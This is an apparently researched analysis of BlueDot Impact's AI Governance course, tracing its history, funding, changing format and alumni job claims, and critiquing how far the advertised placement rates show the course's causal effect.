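# BlueDot Impact's AI Governance course: where alumni work and what the course can claim credit for

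## The AI Governance course and how it is meant to change careers

BlueDot Impact is a nonprofit that runs free online courses on AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. AI governance covers the laws, institutions and international agreements that might steer how companies and states build and use advanced AI. In BlueDot's governance course, now called Frontier AI Governance, small groups meet over video to discuss readings, argue about policy and plan what to do next. BlueDot exists to move people into jobs, so the planning matters as much as the reading. It advertises that a quarter of its graduates, across all its courses, find "impactful roles" within six months. How much one can infer about the governance course from that figure depends on what the course consists of and whom BlueDot admits.

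### From Cambridge reading groups to San Francisco

BlueDot Impact grew out of reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021 and gives August 2022 as its founding date. Its founders had run earlier rounds of the AGI Safety Fundamentals course (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work). *Announcing BlueDot Impact* explained that they set up a separate organisation to concentrate on the courses. They moved to London in 2023 and shifted the headquarters to San Francisco in 2026. By late 2026, according to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, it had a team of 20 and more than 10,000 people had taken a course.

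The AI Governance course grew out of a programme announced in late November 2021, though BlueDot dates its expansion into governance to 2023. The announcement, titled *AI Governance Course*, described eight weeks of reading and discussion followed by a four-week project, at two to four hours a week. The Cambridge organisers released a governance curriculum the same week, ahead of a round planned for January to March 2022, according to an update to *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application*. BlueDot's date therefore marks the start of governance teaching under its own name, and a count of the course's alumni depends on whether it includes the earlier participants. BlueDot found that 37% of its January 2022 cohort were in AI safety roles two years later, but that study followed the AI Alignment course, which teaches the technical side of the field, and does not include these earlier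 governance participants.

Much of the money has come from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. It recommended two grants in 2023, worth about $1.9 million together, which the foundation Good Ventures lists as *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2023)* and *BlueDot Impact — General Support (July 2023)*. In August 2024, Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $4,977,548 over two years, but its grants list later showed $2,468,511 for the same grant. Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)* dates the change to February 2025. Good Ventures also lists a 2025 grant of $25,649,888 over three years. The four grants total about $30 million, counting the 2024 grant at its reduced size. More than half of the $71 million that BlueDot reported in late 2026 must therefore have come from other donors or other grants.

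Until 2024, the grant descriptions gave BlueDot's purpose as helping people "increase the impact of their careers". A funder who pays for career changes has good reason to ask how many of them would have happened anyway.

### Fifteen hours or sixty

In 2024 the governance course took about five hours a week for twelve weeks, or roughly 60 hours. AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Course*, published under the brand BlueDot then used for its alignment and governance courses, describes two phases. For the first eight weeks, participants spent two to three hours a week on readings and exercises and another two in a live session with a facilitator and about five other people. For the last four, each participant worked on their own project and got weekly feedback from others working on similar topics. BlueDot gave one certificate for the taught weeks and a second for a finished project, so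 a "graduate" of this version could be someone who stopped after week eight.

BlueDot also offered a shorter alternative. AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Fast-Track* set out five consecutive days of reading and discussion, about 15 hours in total, with no project. Six rounds were scheduled for early 2025, and the last began on 24 February. BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance Fast-Track*, a listing for the same course, listed 20 places in each round.

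Luke Drago, a former participant who joined the staff, later cut the twelve-week course to five weeks, according to BlueDot Impact's July 2025 job advertisement, *(Senior) AI Governance Specialist*. In December 2025 BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance* advertised a course that would cover the subject in less than 30 hours. By November 2026 the course had grown to 40 hours in six units, which participants take over six days or six weeks, according to BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance*. Each unit combines four to five hours of preparation with a two-hour discussion led by someone who works in AI governance.

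In spring 2026 BlueDot treated its introductory AGI Strategy course as a prerequisite for the AI Governance course, but by November it required no earlier course and only advised applicants to have some familiarity with AI's capabilities and risks.

These differences make a single placement rate hard to interpret. Someone who spent three months on the course, wrote a policy paper and met the same group every week has had a different experience from someone who spent five days on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of people from a long course find relevant jobs and 10% from a short one. If the two courses are the same size, the pooled rate is 25%. If the short course grows to three times the size of the long one, the pooled rate falls to 17.5%, although neither course got worse. BlueDot's advertised 25% also pools subjects, since the graduates it describes include machine-learning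 engineers and biologists as well as people heading for policy work. The rate for the governance course alone could be well above or well below the advertised figure.

### How the course is supposed to lead to a job

BlueDot Impact's theory of change (its account of how its courses produce the results it wants) has three steps: find great people, motivate and equip them, and connect them to opportunities. In 2025 BlueDot added a step before these. The specialist in charge of each subject would first work out what was blocking progress in the field, then recruit people who could fill the gap.

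Looking back on 2023, BlueDot Impact said it had run all its courses part-time because it expected the people it most wanted to be busy already. Applicants to the governance course can now choose the six-day intensive instead. In spring 2026, BlueDot Impact said it was rejecting about 75% of applicants to Frontier AI Governance, many of whom it considered good candidates who had picked the wrong course. It wanted people who had already begun to engage with the governance of the most advanced AI systems, who could name a concrete gap that the course would fill, and whose plans went beyond "apply for fellowships". It also asked applicants to consider whether they would act on the course fully within six months. According to BlueDot Impact's *Privacy Policy* (2026), language models score the applications against numerical rubrics, and staff then review each applicant and make the decision.

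These are reasonable ways to choose students, but they make the later job figures hard to interpret. BlueDot describes itself as building "a pipeline into the institutions that govern frontier AI" and looks for applicants with a good chance of ending up in them. If it is any good at spotting such people, its graduates would do better than average even if the course taught them nothing.

Participants get an overview of the field, ways of weighing risks and policies, and a group that expects them to have done the reading. Sessions have included role-plays, case studies and debates. The 2024 course also had a project phase, which gave participants work to show an employer, and BlueDot said that top projects had put people in touch with policy teams in national governments. The spring 2026 curriculum had no separate project phase, but its sixth and last unit was *Finding Your Leverage Point*,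 and participants now leave with a "roadmap" for choosing a next step.

The most direct part of the scheme is the link to employers. In its 2024 funding proposal, BlueDot said that it shared data with partner organisations to help them identify promising candidates for open roles. These partners included the AI company Anthropic; Constellation, a Berkeley research centre for people working on AI safety; and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. The 2024 course offered introductions to recruiters to participants who agreed, and the current privacy policy allows BlueDot to pass information to organisations with relevant opportunities if applicants consented when applying. In its 2025 job advertisement, BlueDot said the governance specialist would spend 30% of their time on placement, the same share as on designing the training. Placement included connecting graduates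 to openings, building relationships with hiring managers and tracking what graduates went on to do.

BlueDot does not promise jobs, and Frontier AI Governance includes no full-time research placement. Some alumni can, however, get a Career Transition Grant of $20,000 to $200,000, which BlueDot offers to people who want to leave their jobs and move into the field. When a graduate changes careers on one of these grants, BlueDot may deserve much of the credit, but little of it for the course's 40 hours of discussion.

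There is some evidence from outside BlueDot that employers value its courses. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours asked 38 leaders of AI safety organisations how people could best prepare for a job, and its *Survey results* list BlueDot's courses first among the programmes mentioned more than once. 80,000 Hours' *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* reports that several respondents thought a BlueDot course or a fellowship could give talented people, or people with one to three years of relevant experience, enough knowledge of AI to be hired outside technical research. This is decent evidence that the course can help people get hired, though these employers had in mind candidates who already had talent or experience. BlueDot heard something similar in its own interviews with hiring managers. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*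 reports that employers most lacked people with a strong track record who could lead work independently, and six weeks of evening discussions can't provide that track record.

### When is a job the course's doing?

An invented example helps separate the questions. Ruth, a civil servant who works on transport regulation, takes the AI Governance course in March. In September she joins a government team that writes AI policy.

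Ruth's new job is a **placement**, meaning a job that an alumnus holds after the course, whether or not the course helped them get it. The job need not be new. BlueDot has recruited policymakers who already work on AI, and a colleague of Ruth's who worked on the AI team before, during and after the course would also count as an alumnus working in government.

Whether the course deserves credit depends on the **counterfactual**, meaning what would have happened to the same person, or the same job, without it. If Ruth had applied for the post in February, before the first session, and the hiring manager never asked about the course, she would almost certainly have got the job anyway. But suppose the team had turned her down a year earlier because she knew nothing about AI, she heard about the new vacancy from her facilitator, and the manager hired her because of the paper she wrote for her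 project. Then it is hard to see how she would have got the job without the course. In a middle case, she would have taught herself the subject and made the same move two years later. The course would then have added two years of AI policy work, which is valuable, but much less so than a whole career.

Testimonials can supply some of these facts. Matthew Bradbury, an economist who moved to the UK Government's AI Directorate, called the course "the first step in my career in AI safety". Alexandra Souly, who joined what is now the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI, credited a BlueDot course with prompting her change of career. She said she then received funding to quit her job, returned to university, attended a machine-learning bootcamp and interned at a research centre. Her account makes it plausible that the course influenced her, but several programmes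 could each count her as a success.

Neither of them can observe what would have happened if they hadn't enrolled, so neither can rule out a **selection effect**, a difference in outcomes that arises because motivated or able people choose, or are chosen for, the course. Ruth had been reading about AI for months, and BlueDot admitted her partly because she had a plan. If 25 out of 100 people like her move into AI policy within six months of finishing, and 15 out of 100 equally keen and qualified people move without the course, the course accounts for ten of the 25 moves. If 24 move without it, the course accounts for one. The 25% figure is the same in both cases, so estimating the course's effect requires comparing alumni with similar people who did not take it. Such people are hard to find. The reading lists are public, and BlueDot estimated after 2023 that more than 100 local groups were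 using its curricula to run their own courses, so someone without a BlueDot certificate may have studied much the same material.

If Ruth had never applied, the team would probably have hired somebody else. **Displacement** occurs when an alumnus takes a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled. If Ruth displaced someone, her career has changed but the team is no better staffed, and the field gains only if the runner-up does useful AI policy work elsewhere. How often displacement happens depends on how scarce good candidates are. BlueDot thinks they are very scarce. In late 2025 it put the number of people working full-time on AI safety at about 2,000 and said the field needed 100,000 by 2030. But that target is BlueDot's view of how many people should be doing the work, and displacement depends on how many suitable people apply for the jobs that exist. The hiring managers'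 complaints suggest that an experienced official like Ruth might fill a post that would otherwise stay empty. For a junior post with a long shortlist, the runner-up would probably have done about as well.

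## 2022 to 2024: the first alumni study and the 2023 impact report

BlueDot first tried to count career changes across a whole class in May 2024. The class had taken the AI Alignment course, not the governance course, in early 2022. According to BlueDot, 450 people had applied, 342 were offered places, and each student cost roughly £440. BlueDot judged that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety when they were offered places. Two years later, it counted 123 who were doing so more or less full-time.

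### How BlueDot counted

BlueDot based the starting figure on application forms, which had asked for a CV or LinkedIn profile, any experience in AI safety, and career plans. For the later figure, it searched each person's LinkedIn profile, website and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety, and sent alumni a survey in January 2024. Because the second search was more thorough, someone who was already doing a little alignment research in 2021 but left it off the form could be counted in 2024 as a new entrant.

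The count could also be too low, since an alumnus who had no public profile and ignored the survey would probably be counted as not working in the field. BlueDot published no response rate, so we don't know how many such people there were. In the summer 2021 round of the course, 83 of 168 participants filled in the feedback form within a few months of finishing, and a survey sent two years later might well get a lower response rate.

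The published percentage is slightly too high, since 123 out of 342 is 36%, not 37%. A class of between 329 and 336 people would give 37%, so BlueDot may have left a few people out of the total without saying so. A bigger problem is that 342 is the number of offers, which BlueDot used because it had no reliable record of who did the readings or attended the sessions in 2022. Jamie Bernardi, a co-founder of BlueDot who had helped run the course, later put the average completion rate of BlueDot's courses at about 75% in *How Educational Courses Help Build Fields* (2024). At that rate, about 85 of the 342 never finished, and the 123 include any of them who now work on AI safety.

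The size of the field offers a rough check on BlueDot's figure. Organisations working on AI safety had about 400 staff in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, though these counts miss many academics and independent researchers. If the total in early 2024 was around 750, this one class made up about a sixth of the field and nearly a third of its growth since 2022. That is possible, since there were few structured introductions to alignment at the time, but it suggests that either the field was much bigger than those counts or BlueDot defined working on AI safety broadly.

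### Twenty people or 105

If all 18 of the people who started in the field were still there, 105 of the 123 were newcomers. In their applications, 85 of these newcomers had written that they wanted to work on AI safety and had tentative plans for getting there. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career.

BlueDot read these 20 people's survey answers and compared what they had planned in January 2022 with what they later did. In the body of the study, BlueDot wrote that "most of" them would not be working in AI safety without the course, but in the conclusion it made that claim about all 20.

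The cost of each career move depends heavily on the choice of whom to credit. The whole course cost about £150,000, at £440 for each of the 342.

| Newcomers credited to the course | Share of the class | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 11, the fewest that "most of" 20 allows | 3.2% | about £13,700 |
| 20, as in the study's conclusion | 5.8% | about £7,500 |
| 105, every newcomer | 30.7% | about £1,430 |

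Even the highest of these costs is less than $20,000, the smallest Career Transition Grant BlueDot now offers. If the course brought 11 people into the field who would otherwise have stayed out, it was good value by its funders' standards.

It is hard to say whether it did. BlueDot's group of 20 included people who had planned a different career and people who had no career plans. Those without plans could still have been interested in AI safety, since everyone in the group had applied for eight weeks of reading about AI alignment. Then, in November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT. Bernardi recalled that the landscape changed dramatically and that AGI was suddenly a regular subject in the news. Some people without plans in January 2022 would surely have found their way into AI safety in 2023 without the course.

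BlueDot had no comparison group that could show how many. It could have built one from the 108 applicants it had rejected, since it held their CVs and career plans too. Looking up their LinkedIn profiles would have taken a few days. The comparison would have been imperfect, because whatever led the organisers to reject someone might also put off an employer. A regression discontinuity, which compares applicants just above and just below an admission cutoff, would remove much of that problem.

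The organisers made offers to 76% of applicants in 2022, whereas BlueDot was accepting only about 25% of applicants to its governance course in spring 2026. Most of the selection effect in the 2022 figures must therefore have come from who chose to apply. Bernardi wrote that most people who took the course had read a book or a few blog posts about AI safety beforehand.

BlueDot was also evaluating its own course. Dewi Erwan, whom BlueDot Impact's *Blog* credits as the study's author, had run the 2022 course with Bernardi. Three weeks after the study, Erwan published an appeal for $5 million in which BlueDot repeated the rise from 5% to 37% and described the 123 as working in "impactful AI safety roles". The appeal left out the split between the 20 and the 85, the study's most informative finding. Still, BlueDot did publish the split in the study, although reporting only the total of 105 would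 have been more flattering.

### The case for the other 85

BlueDot argued, from the survey answers of the 85, that the course helped them find good roles sooner and do better work in them. It did not claim that they would otherwise have stayed out of the field. The argument is plausible, and this benefit could be worth more than the 20 conversions. If the course brought each of the 85 into the field six months early, it added about 42 years of AI safety work, at a cost of roughly £3,500 per year of work. If it brought each of them in one month early, it added seven years, at about £21,000 per year.

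To choose between these numbers, BlueDot would need to know when each person started their first AI safety job, and when people with similar plans who did not take the course started theirs. A single count in 2024 is not enough, because someone who would have started in 2023 anyway and someone who would otherwise have waited until 2026 would both be among the 85.

It would also help to know how many of the 342 had said they wanted to work on AI safety. The share of them who moved into the field within two years would be 85% if 100 had said so, but only about a third if 250 had. The claim about better work needs different evidence, such as ratings from managers or from reviewers who did not know which researchers had taken the course.

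Feedback from an earlier round, the summer 2021 course, hints at the size of the effect. Participants who returned the form after the course put their chance of pursuing a career in AI safety at 68% on average, and recalled that it had been 57.5% before they started. Recalled estimates are unreliable, and people who liked the course were probably more likely to return the form. But the answers are consistent with BlueDot's view that the course mostly encouraged people who were already leaning towards such a career.

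A 2023 survey by Open Philanthropy, one of BlueDot's funders, is less encouraging. It covered 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and asked them to name, without prompting, the four biggest influences on their careers. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), by a member of the team that ran the survey, 82 people named a university group, 66 named 80,000 Hours, and five named the online version of AGI Safety Fundamentals.

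Five out of 329 is very few for a course that had taught several hundred people by then. But the survey team recruited respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that run such programmes. A course can also bring someone's career forward by six months without being among the four biggest influences on it. Some of the course's effect may also be counted under university groups. Adam Kaufman, who works at Redwood Research, joined an AI Safety Fundamentals reading group run by students at Harvard, and credits the Harvard group. Ryan Kidd, who directs the research training programme MATS, completed the first AI Safety Fundamentals course but did not include it among the seven influences he listed when asked what had mattered most to his career.

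### What a student costs

BlueDot gave no breakdown of the £440. The organisers offered facilitators £800 each for the round, which comes to about £160 a student in groups of five. Two staff members spent two weeks assessing applications, and one spent another three months on logistics. BlueDot did not say whether the figure also covers curriculum design or a share of overheads. It almost certainly leaves out the students' time, which at five hours a week for eight weeks would come to more than 13,000 hours. It also wouldn't include any later grant, bootcamp or internship that an alumnus needed before being hired.

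In the June 2024 appeal, BlueDot put its cost at £1,200 a student in 2023 and expected this to fall to £550 in 2024. At £1,200 a student, each of the 20 conversions would have cost about £20,500 instead of £7,500. BlueDot did not explain why the figure had risen from £440. It spent 2023 redesigning courses and building software, so the £1,200 figure may cover the whole organisation and the £440 figure only the running of a single course.

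Recruitment also became more expensive. BlueDot relied on word of mouth until 2023 but bought advertisements in 2024. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reported that each accepted applicant from LinkedIn advertising cost £228, more than half the full cost of a place two years earlier.

### What BlueDot measured instead

BlueDot summarised its 2023 work in an impact report in March 2024, when it had sent out the alumni survey but not yet published any results. The report describes operational progress and contains no career outcomes. BlueDot said it had redesigned the alignment course, written new courses on governance and pandemics, and built a platform that recorded who finished the readings and attended the sessions. It had also automated moving students between groups, which used to take staff five to ten minutes per student. With the same number of staff, it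 could start a course every month instead of every four or five months.

These are improvements, and later studies would need attendance records to separate people who finished a course from people who dropped out. But the improvements don't show what students did next. According to the report, BlueDot's 2,000 or so AI safety graduates included people at major AI companies and in governments, but it doesn't give the number who had worked there before they enrolled.

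BlueDot printed three anonymous testimonials as evidence of the courses' value to students, and two of them concern governance. One student said they could now hold their own in conversations with AI governance experts. Another said they had met someone during the project weeks and planned to do governance research with them. Both are benefits one would hope for from a good course, but they aren't evidence that it helped anyone get a job.

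BlueDot's reviews of individual courses had narrower aims. In his review of the June 2024 alignment course, Adam Jones explained that BlueDot wanted more people doing useful work on important problems, but many graduates needed further training first. Even with perfect information about its graduates and its own contribution, BlueDot would have had to wait a long time for results. Jones therefore used proxies, mainly attendance and projects.

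By those measures the course was doing reasonably well. Attendance at the eighth session was 67%, down from 71% in the March 2024 round. Half of the participants submitted a project, compared with 36% in March and 17% in February 2023. Judges rated 56% of the projects high-quality, up from 42%. But BlueDot first formally recruited judges for the June round, so some of that rise could have come from a change in who did the marking. His earlier review, *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, also relied on attendance and projects.

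Jones's judgements about skills may be more informative about job prospects. He thought the course was doing an "okay, but not excellent" job of developing critical thinking, clear writing and a sense for good research ideas, skills he said many hiring managers found lacking in newcomers. He thought most participants had gone from poor to okay at choosing research ideas. That improvement is believable for a part-time course, but it is modest support for a claim about careers.

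### Can anyone know the counterfactual?

In March 2024, six days after the impact report, Bernardi argued that a course's effect on careers is close to unmeasurable, partly because the benefits often come long after the course ends. He also wrote that "you'll never know the counterfactual", because people take courses on subjects that already interest them. He still thought the best available statistic was the number of alumni who took a next step in the field. BlueDot published that sort of figure two months later.

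He recommended setting narrower aims. A course provider can't easily show that it changed someone's career, but it can count how many students finished a project that builds towards one, or test what they learned. This is sensible advice for improving a course, and Jones more or less followed it. Narrower aims also make it easier, though still not simple, to judge what the course caused. Few people write a policy paper unprompted, so most finished projects probably owe something to the course, but some participants in the 2021 round submitted work they would have completed anyway. Whether finishing a project leads to a job is harder to establish and remains untested.

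"Never" is also too strong. Bernardi is right that nobody can say which alumni owe their jobs to the course, but BlueDot could estimate its average effect. If it admitted applicants it was unsure about by lottery and followed everyone for two years, the difference between those admitted and those rejected would give a fair estimate.

### Why the alignment figures don't transfer to governance

By late October 2024, BlueDot Impact had published almost nothing systematic about where governance students went after the course. Its list of posts up to then includes several reviews of the alignment course, but no alumni survey or course review for any governance round. BlueDot did publish an analysis of which advertisements had worked for the governance course, so it evidently knew a fair amount about how students found the course.

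The 36% from the alignment course can't substitute for the missing governance figure, because the governance course attracted different people. AI Safety Fundamentals aimed it at policymakers, policy researchers and technical people who wanted to contribute to governance, and by 2026 BlueDot Impact was also looking for lawyers, diplomats, journalists and national security professionals. Many of these people already had careers in institutions that deal with AI. The alignment class began with 5% of its members in the field, and a governance class could easily begin with several times that share.

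The job market was also different in May 2023, when Stein-Perlman (2023) complained in *AI strategy career pipeline* that AI governance had as few openings as ever and that several summer research programmes had disappeared. Ben Garfinkel of GovAI replied that its summer fellowship was accepting about 5% of applicants and turning away people who seemed really promising. Peter Wildeford of the research organisation Rethink Priorities thought there was a bigger shortage of permanent jobs for people who had finished a fellowship. An alumnus who won a place in that market probably displaced someone nearly as good.

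Will Aldred, a participant in the discussion who had taught on the governance course in early 2022, estimated that the curriculum provided about 90% of the course's value. Since anyone could read the curriculum online, he advised people to start on their own instead of waiting for the next round. This is one facilitator's impression, and he allowed that the discussions might have improved since. If he was roughly right, enrolling added little to what a determined reader could get for free, and a comparison between students and similar people outside the course would show only a small difference.

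BlueDot would also need to change its method of counting, because a search of online profiles would miss people whose work changes but whose job title doesn't. A software engineer who joins an alignment team usually has a new employer to list on LinkedIn, but a civil servant who starts spending half her week on AI regulation may keep the same title.

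## 2024 to 2026: reported jobs in governments, AI institutes, think tanks and companies

BlueDot does not seem to have repeated its study of the 2022 alignment class. From mid-2024 it instead described its alumni's careers in funding appeals, job advertisements and course pages. The totals it gave cover all its courses, with no separate number for governance students.

| When | What BlueDot claimed | Out of how many | What BlueDot left undefined |
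|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Alumni developed Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policies, ran evaluations at the UK institute and worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind | 2,000 trained | How many alumni did each, and which course they took |
| 2025 | Around 1,000 graduates work in "high-impact jobs" | About 5,000 trained | "High-impact", and whether the job began before the course |
| 2026 | "Hundreds" of graduates work at Anthropic, DeepMind and the UK institute | Over 7,000 trained | The actual number, and what they do there |
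| March to November 2026 | 25% of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months | Not given | "Impactful", "graduate", the classes covered and the source of the data |

### From three examples to a quarter of graduates

The 2024 examples are the most specific. BlueDot Impact wrote that alumni had "gone on to" develop the Responsible Scaling Policies, Anthropic's rules for the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. That wording implies the work came after the course. But the three examples could describe three people out of 2,000. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is also a more likely career for someone from the alignment course than for someone from the governance course.

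BlueDot Impact said in a 2025 job advertisement that around 1,000 of the roughly 5,000 people it had trained (20%) were in high-impact jobs, and that it planned to place another 1,000 that year. It gave the same figure of 1,000 people in high-impact jobs when it advertised for a governance specialist in mid-2025, and again in an advertisement written after a grant in July. If the plan had been working, the figure should have been rising towards 2,000. BlueDot's early 2026 advertisement for someone to lead its own hiring, *Head of Talent*, lists some employers of its alumni but gives no number of people placed.

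BlueDot Impact's goal of placing 1,000 people in jobs in 2025 was always a stretch. It reports 400 participants in 2022, 900 in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, a total of 4,800. In March 2026 it was advertising "6,000+" alumni, so between 1,200 and 2,200 people took a course over those fifteen months. To meet the goal, BlueDot would have had to find jobs for at least 45% of these newcomers, or for many people who had finished earlier.

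BlueDot has given one much smaller number that is closer to a count of jobs it helped fill. In the mid-2025 advertisement, it said that Adam Jones, who had led the alignment course, "directly connected tens of promising graduates to impactful roles". Even if several colleagues each connected as many graduates, most of the 1,000 must have found their jobs some other way or had them already.

The 2026 claim that "hundreds" work at just three named employers comes from a profile that BlueDot Impact posted on a recruitment site. A year earlier, the same three employers were only examples of where the 1,000 worked. The new claim may be true, but it also looks like the result of shortening the old sentence. It also doesn't specify roles, and an alumnus at Anthropic could be a safety researcher, a lawyer or a salesperson.

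The 25% claim was still on BlueDot Impact's homepage in November 2026. BlueDot does not say what makes a role impactful, how many graduates it counted or how it found out about their jobs, an omission that an outside audit criticised in 2026. Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact* includes a copy of the homepage from 20 March 2026 that shows the same figure. By that date, six months had passed only for people who finished a course by about September 2025. The current 40-hour governance course did not exist then, since BlueDot was still advertising a version of under 30 hours in December 2025. So unless BlueDot has recalculated the rate since March and got 25% again, the figure includes nobody who took the current course.

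### Twenty-five employers

BlueDot Impact's page for the governance course lists 25 organisations under the words "Our alumni work at". Its *Technical AI Safety* page, for a course aimed at engineers and researchers, lists the same 25 in the same order, so the list doesn't show where governance alumni in particular work. An organisation needs only one alumnus to be listed, and that person may have taken any BlueDot course.

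Three of the 25 are international bodies: the European Commission, the United Nations and NATO. All three are very large, and most of their staff do not work on AI. The list includes no national ministry, although Matthew Bradbury, one of the governance course's best-documented graduates, works in the UK Government's AI Directorate.

The UK AI Security Institute is the only government AI institute among the reported employers. The independent organisations METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety also test AI systems or research how to make them safe. These employers hire many technical researchers, so a good share of their BlueDot alumni probably came through the alignment course.

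Think tanks and university centres do the work closest to what the governance course teaches. The list has five: RAND, GovAI, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) and the Harvard Kennedy School. The number of governance graduates at these five, with their start dates, would be more useful for BlueDot to publish than the other 20 names combined.

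The AI companies on the list are Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but the course may not always have come before the job. In its 2024 appeal, BlueDot Impact said that it had "trained technical staff at OpenAI and Anthropic", along with government policymakers and journalists at leading publications. This suggests that these people already had those jobs when they enrolled. BlueDot could therefore truthfully list OpenAI, Anthropic and *Time* magazine without having helped anyone get hired there.

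Six more of the organisations named train, advise, house or fund people in the field: MATS, 80,000 Hours, Constellation, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, the Talos Network and Coefficient Giving, which is BlueDot's major funder. The last is SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. It is unclear whether "work at" includes people on temporary fellowships. If it does, someone who spends a few months in the MATS research programme may count as working at MATS.

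The list has also changed quickly. The March copy in Longterm Wiki had 12 names, including Apple, the OECD and Amnesty International. By November BlueDot had dropped those three and added 16, most of them AI safety organisations. The new list looks much more like the field BlueDot is trying to staff, but BlueDot could have just chosen different names from the same alumni records.

### The alumni BlueDot names

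Bradbury is the clearest governance case. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Operations Bootcamp*, a page for another short course, lists him as a graduate of the AI Governance course. In a testimonial published by AI Safety Fundamentals, he said the course gave him friends he still had and bridged the gap between economics and his government job. This is evidence that the course influenced him, from the person best placed to notice. He did not say when he applied for the job, whether he was already a civil servant, or whether anyone at BlueDot introduced him to the team.

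The same bootcamp page labels Mishka Nemes, an adviser on responsible AI and skills at the Alan Turing Institute, as a governance graduate. It lists Sabrina Shih, an AI policy manager at the Responsible AI Institute, as a graduate of the alignment course, so a policy job is not reliable evidence that someone took the governance course.

Luke Drago is another confirmed governance graduate. He then took a job at BlueDot, where he redesigned the course he had taken. BlueDot credits that job with making him a leader in his field, and points out that a year later he co-authored *The Intelligence Curse*, on how AGI could change the economy. The course plainly led to a job for him, but very few graduates can work at BlueDot, which is the experience it credits for his career.

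Alexandra Souly, of the UK AI Security Institute, is harder to classify as a governance graduate. Her testimonial appeared on the governance course's page and referred to "this course", but AI Safety Fundamentals did not label her a governance graduate, and every later step she described was technical. She heard about her bootcamp, MLAB, and her internship at CHAI, an AI research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, through the course's community. Without the course, she might have missed both, so it may deserve more credit than its hours of teaching suggest.

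Kris Bar had left quantum computing and was already working in the UK government on the Online Safety Act, a law on harmful online content, before he moved into AI safety. According to BlueDot Impact's podcast episode *Is It Possible To Be a Good Guy in AI?*, he changed direction because he thought policymakers were engaging too slowly with the risks of advanced AI. He credited "the BlueDot course" with giving him technical grounding, without specifying which course. It seems to have prepared him better for a change he had other reasons to make.

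Other guests on the podcast have looser ties to the courses. David Conrad came from start-ups and now works at Talos, which places people in European AI policy jobs. In BlueDot Impact's *BlueDot Stories*, he credits mentors, courses and community together. Ashyana-Jasmine Kachra, a manager at Google DeepMind who previously worked at OpenAI, taught on the governance course. BlueDot Impact's *Quitting OpenAI When Everyone Else Wanted In* does not present her as a graduate, so her jobs at two of the most impressive employers on the list are not evidence that the course gets people hired there.

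The testimonials on the 2024 governance page also included one from Michael Aird of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Nothing there presents him as an alumnus, though readers could easily assume he was one. He praised only the reading list, which he called probably the best public one on AI governance, and said he recommended it to new staff on his research team. If anything, this suggests that people in think tanks were getting a good part of the course's value without enrolling.

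BlueDot picked all these people because their stories reflect well on it, so the stories don't show how common such outcomes are. They do suggest that, when things go well, the course gives people an introduction to the subject, some confidence and a set of contacts, though none of these people describes being hired because of the certificate.

### A quarter of 10,000

In late 2025 BlueDot Impact estimated that about 2,000 people worldwide worked full-time on AI safety. In October 2026 its chief executive, Dewi Erwan, said in a podcast announced by BlueDot that "two to three thousand" people worked full-time on making AI go well. If the 25% figure applied to all 10,000 BlueDot alumni, and every impactful role were a full-time AI safety job, 2,500 alumni would work in the field. That would be at least five-sixths of the field, and more than the whole field if it has only 2,000 people.

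That can't be right, but the comparison is a little unfair to BlueDot. It advertises a rate for "graduates", while the 10,000 includes people who took a course without finishing it. If three-quarters finished, the average completion rate Jamie Bernardi gave, there are 7,500 graduates and the 2,500 falls to 1,875. Many of these graduates finished less than six months ago. Counting only the 6,000 or so people who had enrolled by March 2026 leaves 4,500 graduates and about 1,125 roles. Some of those roles will be in biosecurity, which the estimates of the AI safety field leave out. If biosecurity accounts for a fifth of them, 900 remain.

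Nine hundred people would still make up 30% to 45% of the whole field, and all of them would have found their jobs within six months of a BlueDot course. The true share of alumni in the field would have to be higher, because it would also include people who took longer to find jobs and people who already worked in the field before they enrolled. BlueDot's published figure for the 2022 alignment class was 37% after two years.

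"Impactful roles" may cover much more than full-time AI safety jobs. There are hints of this on the technical course's page, where BlueDot Impact lists fellowships, technical policy jobs and starting a new project among the places the course leads. It says alumni have gone on to all eight fellowships it names. A three-month fellowship, a funded research project and a civil servant's transfer to a team that deals with AI might all count. A rate of 25% would then be quite believable for graduates in general, but much less impressive, because some of the people counted would be looking for work again within the year.

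The 25% may also describe only some graduates, such as one strong class or the people who answered a survey. In a hypothetical case, if 2,000 alumni replied and 500 of them reported a new role, the rate would be 25%. But BlueDot would know of only 500 people with roles, and the alumni who didn't reply would probably have done worse.

This explanation fits BlueDot's other numbers better. In November 2026, BlueDot said on the technical course's page that it had trained more than 10,000 people, "with 100s now working on making AI go well". Taken literally, "100s" means fewer than 1,000 people, or under 10% of those trained. BlueDot claimed at least as many in 2025, when it had half as many alumni, though "high-impact jobs" may have been a wider category that included biosecurity. Both explanations could be partly true, and BlueDot could settle the matter by publishing its definition and the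 number of people behind the percentage. Until then, the 25% can't reliably be multiplied by the number of alumni or applied to the governance course.

### Grants, fellowships and a week in London

Since 2025 BlueDot has also paid people to enter the field. BlueDot Impact's *Grants* lists 1,359 Rapid Grants worth $4.3 million by late 2026, as well as 84 Career Transition Grants, 11 grants to journalists and other creators, and 19 to new projects and organisations. The Career Transition Grants total $5.3 million, an average of about $63,000 each. Recipients work full-time on their move into the field and get regular advice and, where useful, introductions, according to BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants*.

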